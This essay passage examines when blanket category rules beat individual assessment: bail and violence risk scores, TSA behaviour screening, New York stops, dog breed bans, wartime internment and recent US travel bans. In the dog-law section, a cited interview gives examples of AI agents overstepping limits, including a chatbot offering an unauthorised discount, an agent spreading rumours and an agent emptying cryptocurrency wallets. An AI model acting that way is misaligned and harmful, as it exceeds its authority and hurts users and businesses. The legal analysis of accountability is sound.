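Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg, the colleague should ignore the formula. The danger is that officials will too often think they have found such an exception.

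In a 2023 study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined American bail judges who could follow or override a formula's advice about whom to release before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the formula, and they seem to have made more use of relevant facts it left out and reacted less to recent dramatic events than the other judges. Discretion therefore improved the decisions of a few judges, but a court can identify such judges only by recording each judge's overrides and their results.

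Even good records leave out what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose two defendants have the same score, and the judge releases the calm one and detains the one who has threatened a witness. If researchers look only at released defendants, people with that score will seem safer than they are. Researchers can partly correct for this where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, because the behavior of the additional people whom a lenient judge releases shows roughly what similar people detained by a strict judge would have done. This method can't show how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved.

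### Violence risk scores

Psychiatrists and parole boards use scores to estimate whether somebody will be violent after release. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples with 24,827 people, about 24% of whom offended over an average of four years. Of the people rated at moderate or high risk of violence, 41% committed a violent offence, compared with fewer than 10% of those rated low. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that 23% of people rated moderate or high by tools for predicting sexual offending committed a sexual offence, and 52% of those rated moderate or high by tools for predicting crime in general committed some offence.

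A hospital that detained everyone with a raised violence score would therefore hold about 2.4 people for each one who would have been violent. By the formula for the action threshold, a 41% chance justifies detention if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is depends on how serious the violence would be and how long detention lasts. A serious assault can ruin a life, but some violent offences are minor, and detention can last for years. If each person were detained for four years, preventing one person's violence would take about ten years of detention in total.

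These percentages depend heavily on the base rate, as the flags at the gate did. In *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2017) built a score called OxMIV from the records of 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia-type illnesses or bipolar disorder. According to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, it flags 62% of patients who go on to commit a violent crime and 6% of the rest, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 10, better than the test at the gate. Only 11% of flagged patients committed a violent crime because the base rate was low, roughly 1.2% as implied by these figures.

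Almost 99% of all the patients were not violent, so the rate of more than 99% among those OxMIV cleared is only a small improvement. The score is still useful if a flag leads to a minor response, such as an extra appointment, but a flagged patient's 11% chance of violence is weak support for detention.

A label such as "high risk" can also mean different things in different places. Singh, Fazel and colleagues, in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, collected data on 13,045 people and found that many studies had never published how often their high-risk group was violent. Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, counted more than 200 tools and found little reliable, unbiased evidence of how accurate they are. They wanted better data partly to prevent discrimination and to keep officials from dropping contentious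 facts, such as demographic ones, before learning how much these contribute.

None of these studies can include violence by people who stayed locked up or violence that nobody reported. A patient with a high score may also get more visits and treatment and so never become violent, in which case an accurate warning is recorded as a false alarm.

### Applying a group's rate to one person

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) asked how precise violence risk scores are when officials use them to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. They had already argued that the scores are almost worthless for this purpose, even if they describe groups fairly well. One example was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a 12-item test that sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 offenders were violent again.

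A sample of 116 gives only a rough idea of the true rate. Hart and colleagues used a standard formula for the 95% margin of error, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With a sample size (n) of 116, the true rate for the group could plausibly lie between 27% and 44%. Hart and colleagues set n to 1 to get a margin for one person, which widened the range to between 3% and 91%. The other categories' ranges were similarly wide and overlapped almost completely, so it seemed that a score could not distinguish one offender from another.

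The mistake is setting n to 1. In the formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes researchers have already observed, which was still 116. With a sample of one person, the rate of violent offenders could only have been 0% or 100%, not 35%. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call the argument seriously mistaken, though they take no position on whether courts should use the scores.

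Hart and colleagues also gave the example of a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond. They calculated that the chance of winning a single deal is 75%, with a margin from 12% to 99%. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, objects that such a margin would suit someone who knew nothing about packs of cards and had seen very few deals. A player who knows the pack is sure that the chance is 75%. Not knowing which card will come up is a different kind of uncertainty.

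In Mossman's example, two sisters bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A ticket pays a dollar if the next penny comes from the Denver mint. Mary names a price, and her sister chooses whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Her sister will sell if the price is too high and buy if it is too low, so Mary does best to name her honest estimate of the chance. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, her estimate is about 17%, so she should set the price at 17 cents. The draws match the offender data exactly, with a Denver penny in place of each offender who was violent again. Mary cannot predict the next penny, but it would be silly for her to charge the same price for every jar.

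Officials who decide about release are in much the same position. They need to know whether a person's probability is above or below the threshold for action, and the group's rate is a sensible estimate if they know nothing else relevant. In Mossman's story the other sister, Kathy, has heard that Denver pennies became rarer over the years, and she uses this to get a slightly different estimate from the same draws. An official who knew something the score left out might do the same.

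Part of the original worry still holds, because Imrey and Dawid treat a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which can differ a great deal. In a category with a 35% rate, half of the offenders might have a 10% chance of violence and the other half a 60% chance. Both halves would get the same score, however many offenders researchers had studied. Individual assessment would improve on the score if it found a fact that separated the two halves, but an expert relying on impressions will not necessarily find one. Critics writing in the same exchange of letters, *Authors' reply*, warned that giving up the scores would make decisions less accurate, leading to more victims or more needless detention.

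Fazel and colleagues were cautious for a different reason. According to the National Elf Service's *Review finds insufficient evidence base*, they think the tools can classify people roughly but cannot safely determine an individual's prognosis, and should not be the only basis for sentencing or release. They object that 41% is a low figure on which to base so serious a decision. This objection would hold even if the figure were exact.

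### Watching passengers for signs of stress

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran one of the largest programmes of individual assessment ever tried. From 2007 its officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually for less than 30 seconds each. They learned 94 signs and gave points for each one they saw. They searched any passenger with enough points, making casual conversation as they did so. If the points kept rising, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

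Officers had to judge whether a passenger looked afraid, so the points system was less mechanical than it looked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2013) that officers made these judgements very differently. Of the 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that some signs were open to interpretation. Across 49 airports, officers picked out between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers had no part in picking out anyone in two years.

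The scientific basis was also weak. GAO looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people correctly told lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else. In experiments, liars tend to move less than people telling the truth, though many people expect them to fidget.

GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme abroad. At first, passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour seemed more likely to need further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. The officers had apparently been responding to how people looked, so their individual assessments relied partly on an unwritten rule about appearance.

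At the 49 airports, officers sent about 61,000 passengers for a search and conversation in two years. They passed 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The average search took 13 minutes, or 36 hours of searching per arrest. The reasons for arrest included drugs, undeclared cash, false papers and outstanding warrants. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for links with terrorism, but the TSA rarely if ever heard the results.

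The government's own 2011 study was much more favourable, finding the programme between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. But the officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour also began the search with many points, so they needed fewer additional points to be referred to the police, and only passengers who were referred could be arrested. At one airport, officers made the random selections by calling out whatever numbers came to mind, so the selections were not truly random.

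The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's criticism of the study, but the TSA later shortened its list of signs and looked for more evidence. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examined the 178 sources that the TSA cited for the new list. Most were sources such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations. Only three gave valid support for any of the signs, and together they covered 8 of the 36. By then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, the TSA had cut the number of officers from about 3,100 to 2,600.

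Nobody knows how many passengers in those years meant to attack a plane, so we can't calculate what share of them the officers missed. If there were none, even perfect officers would have caught none. The record also leaves out any attackers who saw the officers and stayed away. Still, the programme had cost about $900 million by 2012 without producing good evidence that it worked. That fits the trial with mock passengers, in which agents who looked for similar signs caught very few.

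### Street stops in New York

American police may stop someone briefly if they have "reasonable suspicion", which means more than a hunch but less than an arrest requires. New York officers recorded 2.9 million such stops from 2008 to 2012 and noted their reasons on a form. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied the 760,000 stops in which the officer suspected an illegal weapon. These stops are easier to judge than most because a search either finds a weapon or doesn't.

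Goel and colleagues used stops from 2009 and 2010 to build a formula that estimates the probability that officers will find a weapon. It uses only facts an officer could have known before the stop, such as the place, the time, the person's build and the reason for suspicion. They then applied it to 288,158 stops from the next two years. In random pairs of one stop where officers found a weapon and one where they didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 83% of the time.

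Officers found a weapon in only 3% of these later stops. Most of the weapons were knives and about one in ten was a gun, so officers made roughly 330 stops for each gun they found. In 43% of stops, the chance of finding any weapon had been below 1%. Each officer had given a reason for suspecting that particular person, but these reasons, which included "furtive movements", a standard box on the form, were often weak evidence.

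The find rate was 2.5% for Black people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 11% for white people. This gap doesn't by itself prove that officers used a lower threshold for Black people. If they stopped anyone, of any race, with more than a 2% chance of carrying a weapon, the find rate would still be higher in a group where more people had an obvious bulge under the jacket.

Goel and colleagues used their formula to estimate what the find rate would have been if each Black person stopped had been white and nothing else about the stop had changed. The estimate was 3.8%, compared with the actual rate of 2.5%, which suggests some discrimination. But location explained much of the original gap. For Black people stopped in public housing, the find rate was about 1%. It would have been 1.3% if they had been white, and 2% if officers had stopped them on the street in the same precinct.

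Police had in effect come to treat everyone in public housing as a suspect. Training materials told officers to question people in those buildings without reasonable suspicion of trespass, and to arrest anyone who neither left nor showed they had a right to be there. This reversed the usual default by making people, including residents in their own hallways, justify their presence.

Better selection could have avoided most of the stops. Half of the weapons came from the 6% of stops that the formula ranked highest, where officers found a weapon about 25% of the time. In the remaining stops, they found one 1.6% of the time. A simpler rule, which added up points for three reasons for a stop, would have found most of the weapons with 8% of the stops. This is evidence for combining the methods, with an officer noticing somebody and a formula then checking whether the reasons for a stop are good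 enough.

The formula was fitted only to data on people whom officers had already singled out, and Goel and colleagues would apply it only to such people, so the result is not evidence that it could choose people from a crowd. Officers also filled in the form after the stop, so they may have ticked whichever boxes would justify it. If their pay or promotion depended on the three reasons, those boxes would probably become less informative.

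Most people who carry a knife never stab anyone, so finding a knife usually prevents much less harm than catching an attacker at the gate, and a low find rate is harder to justify. *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, by Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, weighed the costs and benefits of police stops in New York and Nashville and concluded that the stops had not achieved their stated safety goals.

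The forms do not show who left a weapon at home for fear of a search, or who carried one past the police. They also miss some weapons on people who were stopped. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) counts possession as known only where officers frisked the person, which they did in 56% of the 2.9 million stops. Officers filed no form for an unknown number of other stops.

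### Wild animals, domestic animals and breed bans

Under the traditional English and American rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for any harm it does, however tame it seemed, because the law judges the species. A dog's owner is liable only for knowingly keeping a dangerous dog, usually one that has already bitten or threatened somebody, though many places now hold owners liable from the first bite. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a 2026 interview with the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, applies a similar distinction to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Weinstock sorts them by how dangerous they are and by how domesticated they are, meaning whether somebody controls them and can answer for them. An airline's chatbot that offers an unauthorised discount is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and has an obvious owner to sue.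 A military system is a pit bull, because it is dangerous but has an owner. An agent with no clear owner is a fox if it spreads rumours about a programmer, and a wolf if it empties people's cryptocurrency wallets. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a collar naming its owner. This would be a blanket rule, but the maker of a harmless agent could satisfy it by supplying the collar, whereas the owner of a tame wolf can do nothing to satisfy a rule based on species.

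A breed ban treats some dogs more like tigers. Britain has judged dogs both by type and individually for decades. The Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 banned pit bull terriers and three other types, but it also punishes the owner of any dog that is dangerously out of control. Under a law from 1871, magistrates can order the owner of a dangerous dog to control it, or order its destruction. These orders rely on evidence about the particular dog, and the best evidence is often an attack, which comes too late to protect the first victim. A ban can act before an attack, but it judges each dog by others of its type.

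Breed seems to be a poor guide to temperament. In 2022 Morrill and colleagues compared owners' reports on more than 18,000 dogs with genetic data from about 2,000 of them. Breed explained around 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs, so knowing a dog's breed reduces the typical error in predicting its behaviour by only about 5%. The reports mostly covered everyday behaviour, though, and a small average difference between breeds could still matter for rare, severe attacks.

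The danger a dog poses also depends on its size, not just its temperament. A terrier and a dog four times its weight might be equally likely to bite, but the large dog is far more likely to kill. Failing to restrain a dog that goes on to bite is therefore worse when the dog is large, so a lower probability of a bite may justify a muzzle. This argument supports a rule about size and strength, which would also cover many breeds that nobody proposes to ban.

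Studies have reached different results on whether breed bans reduce dog bites. Nilson and colleagues (2018) found no effect on bites treated at the hospital in Odense after Denmark banned more breeds in 2010. Raghavan and colleagues (2013) studied the Canadian province of Manitoba, where some towns had banned pit bulls and others had not, and found somewhat fewer hospital admissions for bites where bans were in force. Both results may be right, because admissions include only serious injuries, which are the ones a ban on powerful dogs should reduce. But towns that adopt a ban may also begin enforcing their leash laws, which could also reduce bites, and hospital records seldom show reliably which breed bit the patient.

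### Britain's XL Bully ban

After several fatal attacks, the British government added the XL Bully, a large and muscular American type, to its list of banned dogs. From December 31, 2023, owners in England and Wales had to keep these dogs muzzled and on a lead in public. Since February 1, 2024, keeping one without a certificate of exemption has been a crime. Kinship's *One Year On* lists neutering among the conditions for a certificate. The official definition is based on shape and height, so a dog can fall under the ban regardless of its parents' breed.

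An exemption lets an existing dog live, but its owner still has to muzzle it in public, even if it is gentle. A court can also spare an unregistered dog after considering its temperament and its owner's character, so the law leaves some room for individual assessment.

A simple rule can still be expensive to enforce, and the XL Bully ban has been, because officers have to measure dogs and pay for kennels. *A Dog Ban Debate Exposes Britain's Cultural Tensions* (2026), from the conservative American outlet PJ Media, reports that police seized more than 4,500 XL Bullies in the first year. Police forces in England and Wales had 120 specialist dog officers before the ban. They trained another 100 and planned for 40 more, and some areas took dog handlers away from other work.

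The dogs suffered some of the harm. Webb (2026), in *XL bullies ‘demonised’, despite incident report drop*, writes that the RSPCA, an animal charity, received 609 reports of cruelty or neglect involving XL Bullies in 2023, 1,235 in 2024 and 849 in 2025. The charity suspects that the ban put pressure on owners and made the dogs a target. Publicity may also have led more people to recognise the type and report what they saw.

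Elliott reports in *Britain's dog attack crisis* that police recorded 16,040 attacks causing injury in 2020 and 29,400 in 2025, and that the number kept rising after the XL Bully ban. These figures are a weak test of the ban because they cover every breed, though critics take them as proof that it failed. If XL Bullies caused 5% of attacks and the ban prevented half of those, it would reduce the total by 2.5%, which would be hard to see while attacks were growing by about 13% a year.

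The ban's effect should also build up slowly, since tens of thousands of exempt dogs are still alive and neutering reduces their number only as they die without offspring. Muzzles may prevent some attacks in parks and streets, but the muzzle rule doesn't apply indoors. Of the three deaths in April 2026 that Elliott describes, at least two followed attacks at a house.

By spring 2026 the government was defending the XL Bully ban while admitting it had to do more. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports that vets and animal charities wanted measures against bad breeding and poor socialisation instead of breed bans. In *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026), the criminologist Lisa Sparkes likewise argues that the law should focus on owners and training. An officer who meets a dog in a park can see only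 its shape, though its upbringing may well be a better predictor of an attack.

Nobody can count the attacks prevented by muzzling dogs or stopping them from being bred. The closest substitute would be comparing serious attacks by XL Bullies with those by other large dogs, before and after the ban, allowing for how many there were of each. But those numbers may be unreliable, because owners usually decide what breed to record for their dog, and since 2024 they have had a strong reason not to write "XL Bully".

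## Nationality and ancestry as the category: internment and entry bans

A person's nationality is usually on file, which makes it one of the easiest categories for a government to act on. During the First World War, Britain interned German men aged 16 to 42 as a class. *Internment practices during the First and Second World Wars* (Stibbe and Wünschmann, 2022) says that supporters of internment saw it as protection against spies, and that it also kept men of military age from going home to enlist. Interned civilians had no explicit protection in international law until 1949.

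### Britain's tribunals

When Britain went to war with Germany on September 3, 1939, about 70,000 Germans and Austrians living there became "enemy aliens". Most were refugees from the Nazis, and the government did not want to intern them all. It set up about 120 tribunals to review every German and Austrian over 16. The EHRI Document Blog's *Mapping the German and Austrian population in Great Britain* describes the tribunals' three categories. People in category A went to an internment camp. Those in category B stayed free under restrictions, such as a ban on travelling more than five miles from home. Category C was for people the tribunal cleared completely.

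By October 28 the tribunals had heard 13,031 cases, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament. They had interned 186 people, or 1.4%, restricted another 3,189 and cleared 9,656. An MP complained that standards varied a good deal around the country. Sir John Anderson, the Home Secretary, answered that complete uniformity was difficult, if not impossible.

The tribunals did not have to follow rules of evidence, and their results varied widely. One tribunal in Guildford put 99.7% of people in category C, while the one in Reigate, in the same county, put only 33% there. In Cambridge, a panel of reserve officers asked a student named Max-Otto Loewenstein what school he had been to and whether he played rugby. He showed them a note from a general, and they cleared him. Margot Pogorzelski, a 19-year-old Jewish refugee training as a nurse in Leeds, told her tribunal that she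 could help Britain best by working in a hospital. The tribunal put her in category B, along with 61% of the others it saw.

The tribunals were supposed to assess each person individually, but some seem to have assumed that anyone who had arrived several years before the war was not a genuine refugee. This crude blanket rule was usually wrong.

### Interning people the tribunals had cleared

After Germany's advances in May 1940, an invasion of Britain seemed likely. On May 11 Anderson ordered the internment of all German and Austrian men in a coastal zone in the east and south-east, including those in category C. The police arrested category B men on May 16, category B women on May 28, and category C men from June 25 until mid-July.

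Chief constables could also detain anyone in category C whom they doubted. Hansard (1940) records that in June an MP asked whether the authorities were interning many refugees without giving a reason. Anderson said this was "perfectly true". He wanted to do whatever the military asked for as a matter of necessity unless there were "overwhelming arguments to the contrary", and he ruled out any general review of cases for the time being. Between the autumn and midsummer, the default for most male refugees changed from freedom to detention.

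The government had a reasonable argument for changing its mind. Nobody had learned anything new about most of these refugees, but a spy could now do far more harm. If the danger of invasion made leaving a spy free 1,000 times as bad as interning a harmless person, instead of 100 times, the chance of being a spy that justified internment would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%. A man with a 0.5% chance of being a spy should then be interned in June, even though the same evidence would have justified leaving him free in October.

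But the tribunals had already done the work of examining everyone, and the government could still consult their files. By arresting whole categories, it ignored most of what it knew about each man. It could have begun with the category C cases that had given a tribunal some doubt. However, comparing the Guildford and Reigate tribunals gave grounds for distrusting the files.

Category B caused a separate problem because its consequences changed. At first it led only to mild restrictions, which need less certainty than detention, so a cautious magistrate could put someone in it without much thought. In May the government used the same label to decide whom to lock up, and the nurse in Leeds was then much more likely to be arrested than an identical nurse in Guildford.

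The table compares the tribunals' results (The National Archives, 2015) with the internment figures that Herbert Morrison, Anderson's successor, gave in October 1940 (Hansard, 1940).

| Category | Tribunal results by February 1940 | Interned at some point by October 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 569 | 1,700 |
| B | about 6,700 | 5,000 |
| C | about 66,000 | 13,200 |
| Never classified | – | 2,300 |
| Total | about 73,000 | 22,200 |

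Tribunals had previously left 82% of the internees at liberty. Still, the government interned only about a fifth of category C, partly because the summer arrests covered only men.

Other totals differ from these, mostly because they count different people. The EHRI Document Blog gives 75,665 tribunal cases, using figures that the government compiled in 1941 and may have corrected. Anderson told Parliament that category C held 52,000 people, but he counted only those whom officials also classed as refugees. The rise in category A is harder to explain. Hansard records 415 people interned at or soon after the outbreak of war and 554 more as a result of the tribunals, 969 in all. Officials may have moved some of the other 700 or so into category A later.

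Morrison's figures also leave out Italians. After Italy entered the war on June 10, the government ordered about 4,000 of them interned, including known members of the Fascist Party and others who had lived in Britain for less than 20 years. The camps ran short of space, so Britain shipped more than 7,500 internees to Canada and Australia. On July 2 a German submarine sank one of the ships, the Arandora Star, west of Ireland. The ship was carrying 712 Italians, 438 Germans and 374 British seamen and soldiers, and more than half of them died. The Germans included Nazi sympathisers and Jewish refugees.

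The sinking made the public more sympathetic to the internees. By October the government had released about 4,600 of the Germans and Austrians, and 11,000 were still in British camps. By December it had released 8,000 people of all nationalities and was holding 19,000. The December figures add up to 27,000, close to Morrison's 22,200 plus the 4,000 Italians. Fewer than 5,000 people remained in the camps by 1942.

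The government also released people partly by category. By December it had freed 1,273 men who had applied to join the Pioneer Corps, a branch of the army. When an MP asked how many internees were dangerous, Morrison said that this was a matter of opinion and degree and had no statistical answer. So the government could not say what share of any category it had interned was dangerous.

### Ringle's report and the removal from the West Coast

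The United States faced a similar choice after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The following month Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in Los Angeles, sent his superiors *Japanese Question, Report on*, which advised handling the matter "on the basis of the individual" and not by race. He estimated that fewer than 3% of people of Japanese ancestry, or about 3,500 nationwide, would act as saboteurs or agents. Most of the dangerous ones, he wrote, were already in custody or belonged to societies whose membership the authorities largely knew. He suggested that boards of intelligence officers and Justice Department officials could review individual cases.

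Ringle had studied in Tokyo for three years and had many informants among Japanese Americans. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, in June 1941 he led a night-time break-in at the Japanese consulate in Los Angeles, with help from the police, the FBI and a safecracker borrowed from prison. They found lists of a spy ring's members.

He also used categories. He wanted to detain members of certain pro-Japanese societies, whether or not they were citizens. He thought the Kibei, American-born citizens who had grown up largely in Japan, were the most dangerous group. But these categories were much narrower than ancestry, and joining a society was at least something a person had done.

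His estimate of 3% is not enough on its own to rule out mass removal. With 3,500 dangerous people among about 127,000 on the mainland, detaining everyone would be the better policy if leaving one dangerous person free were more than 35 times as bad as detaining one harmless person. An official afraid of losing an aircraft factory might well think it was. The better argument against removal was that investigators could find most of the dangerous people. If they caught 90% of them, the remaining 350 would be among more than 120,000 harmless people, and leaving one free would have to be about 350 times as bad to justify detaining everyone.

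Ringle also warned that suspicion could create the danger it was meant to prevent. People were already losing their jobs and businesses, and he expected sabotage and riots if this went on. He thought interning everyone would turn many thousands of loyal people against the country.

The navy chose not to challenge the army. On February 19, 1942, President Roosevelt gave the Secretary of War and his commanders the power to exclude anyone from designated areas. The army used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast without first reviewing their cases individually, and sent most of them to camps behind barbed wire. Many were American citizens by birth, but the law barred Japanese immigrants like their parents from becoming citizens.

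The government argued that internment was a military necessity. Japan had won a rapid series of victories, and many people feared an attack on the West Coast. General John DeWitt, the army commander there, cited signals from the shore to enemy submarines, weapons the FBI had found in Japanese homes, and the number of families living near military sites. Congress later set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to examine the decision, and the commission's *Summary* rejects these reasons. Investigators had not confirmed any of the signalling, and most of the confiscated goods were things law-abiding people commonly owned. The army's own General Staff had thought a sustained attack on the coast impossible.

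### Three reasons for excluding everyone

Officials who supported the removal disagreed about why it was necessary. *Ending the Exclusion*, a chapter of the commission's full report, separates three justifications, each leading to a different conclusion about when the exclusion should end.

| Justification | Who held it | When exclusion should end |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry determines loyalty | DeWitt, in his recommendation of February 1942 | After the war, because everyone excluded is a likely enemy |
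| Nobody can tell the loyal from the disloyal | DeWitt's command, in a later defence of the removal | After the war, because no review can clear anyone |
| Officials can tell them apart, but there was no time | Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his assistant John McCloy | As soon as a review clears each person |

In decision-theory terms, the first justification is a claim that the base rate of hostility is very high. The second is a claim that any evidence about an individual has a likelihood ratio of 1. The third is about the harm caused by delay, and it can justify only a temporary rule, because the delay eventually ends.

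DeWitt combined the first two. In January 1943 he said both that "there isn't such a thing as a loyal Japanese" and that investigation could not determine their loyalty. The first statement, if true, would make investigation unnecessary.

The differences mattered little until that month, when the War Department decided to recruit a combat unit from the camps and to review the loyalty of everyone over 17. DeWitt objected that this would admit an original mistake, since the army would not have removed these people if it could have determined their loyalty. His aide Karl Bendetsen worried about the $80 million spent on the camps. If lack of time had been the real reason for removing everyone without review, the army could have reviewed people at the temporary assembly centres, before it built the camps. Bendetsen suggested replying that this had been possible, but thought this was "not such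 a hot public relations answer".

McCloy's side was also inconsistent, since it proposed to let a cleared man work in a war plant but not go home to San Francisco. McCloy's assistant, Captain Hall, defended this by saying that enemy troops might land in civilian clothes. Bendetsen answered that white troops could do the same, and that nobody proposed to remove all white people.

In April, DeWitt sent McCloy a printed report saying that the removal had been necessary because loyalty was impossible to determine, not because time was short. McCloy was furious and had the text changed, and DeWitt set out to destroy every copy of the original. When Bendetsen asked about the basis of the policy in 1943, McCloy told him, "We never thought about it." By the time of DeWitt's report, McCloy saw no military reason to keep loyal people away from the coast, but the War Department did not say so publicly.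 Stimson recommended ending the exclusion in May 1944, but Roosevelt acted only after the election that November.

### How the loyalty reviews worked

Army teams took questionnaires to the camps in February 1943. Question 27 asked men of military age whether they would serve in combat wherever the army sent them. Question 28 asked people to swear allegiance to the United States and give up any allegiance to the Japanese emperor. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, the commission's full report, 68,018 of the 77,957 people eligible to register, or 87%, answered the loyalty question with an unqualified yes. About 5,300 answered no. The rest qualified their answer, left it out or did not register.

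The question was a poor test, because a real agent could simply lie and write yes, while honest people had many reasons to write no. Immigrants from Japan could not become American citizens, so giving up their only nationality would have left them stateless, and the camp authorities soon had to reword the question for them. Some of their children thought giving up allegiance to the emperor meant admitting they had once had it. Others feared that a yes would separate them from their parents, or force the family out of the camp with no money and nowhere to go. Many were just angry, and one man recalled answering no because of the "disgusting and shabby treatment" they had received.

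The results also depended on how officials ran each camp. Minidoka, where the director consulted community leaders beforehand and allowed a full discussion, had the highest share of positive answers. At Tule Lake, where officials allowed hardly any discussion, about 3,000 people refused to register. The call for army volunteers shows the effect of detention more clearly. In Hawaii, which had no mass removal, nearly 10,000 Japanese Americans volunteered, about a third of those of draft age. In the camps, 1,208 of the roughly 10,000 who were eligible volunteered. So the reviews partly measured how the camps had affected people's feelings about the government.

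A board made up mostly of intelligence officers then advised on whom to release. It never settled how to treat people it had no information about. DeWitt saw that presuming loyalty would contradict the reason for the removal, but presuming disloyalty would mean that few people could ever clear themselves, because most were too young to have a record. The board tried a points system, abandoned it, and ended up opposing release if any one of several facts applied to a person, such as a childhood in Japan or a large deposit in a Japanese bank. None of these was illegal or evidence of a plan to do harm.

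The board handled nearly 39,000 cases and opposed release in about 12,600 of them. The civilian agency that ran the camps released about half of those people anyway.

The agency also gathered the supposedly disloyal at Tule Lake, which held 18,422 people between September 1943 and May 1944. Only 26% were there because of their answers to the questionnaire. Another 39% had asked to go to Japan, and 31% were relatives of someone who had to go there. Some people who already lived at Tule Lake declared themselves disloyal to avoid another move, so the questionnaire was weak evidence of who might spy.

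After the war, DeWitt's old command still defended mass control. It argued that wrongly acquitting a thief puts perhaps one more victim at risk, while wrongly clearing a spy could lead to thousands of deaths. This is a fair argument for a lower threshold, but it applies equally to spies of German or Italian descent, and the government never removed American citizens of those backgrounds en masse.

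### Nationality rules since 2001

After the September 11 attacks, the United States used nationality in a milder way. From 2002, a programme known as special registration required men and boys aged 16 or over from 25 countries, nearly all mainly Muslim, to report to immigration offices if they were in the United States on temporary visas. Officials fingerprinted, photographed and questioned them. About 83,000 came forward, and the government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them. It stopped using the list of countries in 2011 and abolished the rules in 2016.

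Special registration used the category only to decide whom to examine, so each man at least got an interview. Its supporters could say that it gave the government a better record of who was in the country. But it relied on people turning up, and a terrorist had good reason to stay away. A student with a minor visa problem risked deportation by registering as the law required. Critics say it led to no known terrorism conviction.

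The entry bans of 2025 and 2026 go further. In June 2025 President Trump barred most nationals of 12 countries and restricted those of seven more. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) attributes these measures to a security review of each country. *Trump Issues Full or Partial Travel Ban for 19 Countries* (Pompilio, 2025) quotes the official reason, that the government had too little information to assess the risks these people posed. A second proclamation, in force since January 1, 2026, extended the rules to 39 countries and to holders of Palestinian Authority travel documents.

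*Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives the government's case in detail. In one country, officials write birth certificates by hand on ordinary paper. In another, anyone willing to pay can obtain any civil document. Others have unreliable criminal records or do not control much of their own territory. An embassy interviewer can check an applicant's story only against records, so examining each applicant may not help much if the records are worthless. Trump also argues that mistakes about immigrants are especially serious because permanent residents are hard to remove.

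This resembles the second justification for the wartime exclusion, that nobody can tell the harmless from the hostile. But Trump's proclamation attributes the problem to bad records rather than to the people themselves, so the ban should end when the records improve. Officials must review it every 180 days. Trump has already lifted the ban on visitors and students from Turkmenistan, after the country improved its identity records and shared more information. The rule therefore gives governments a reason to cooperate, though an applicant from Mali can do nothing about Mali's records.

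The proclamation also relies on how often visitors overstay their visas. The overstay rate for business and tourist visas was 28% for Laos but only 4.3% for Senegal, so nearly 96% of Senegalese visitors did not overstay. Overstaying is far less harmful than a terrorist attack. Visitors from a country may often overstay but almost never commit terrorist attacks, and a single list of countries doesn't show which danger is the reason for the ban.

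The bans exempt permanent residents, diplomats, athletes at major events and some others. A person with two nationalities can enter on a passport from a country not on the list. Officials can also make exceptions for individuals, but only if the journey would serve an American national interest. Proving oneself harmless is not enough, so for most people this is a blanket rule they cannot rebut. The second proclamation also removed a broad exception for immigrants joining their families. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the bans, estimates that it will keep out 140,000 spouses, fiancés and minor children of American citizens and permanent residents.

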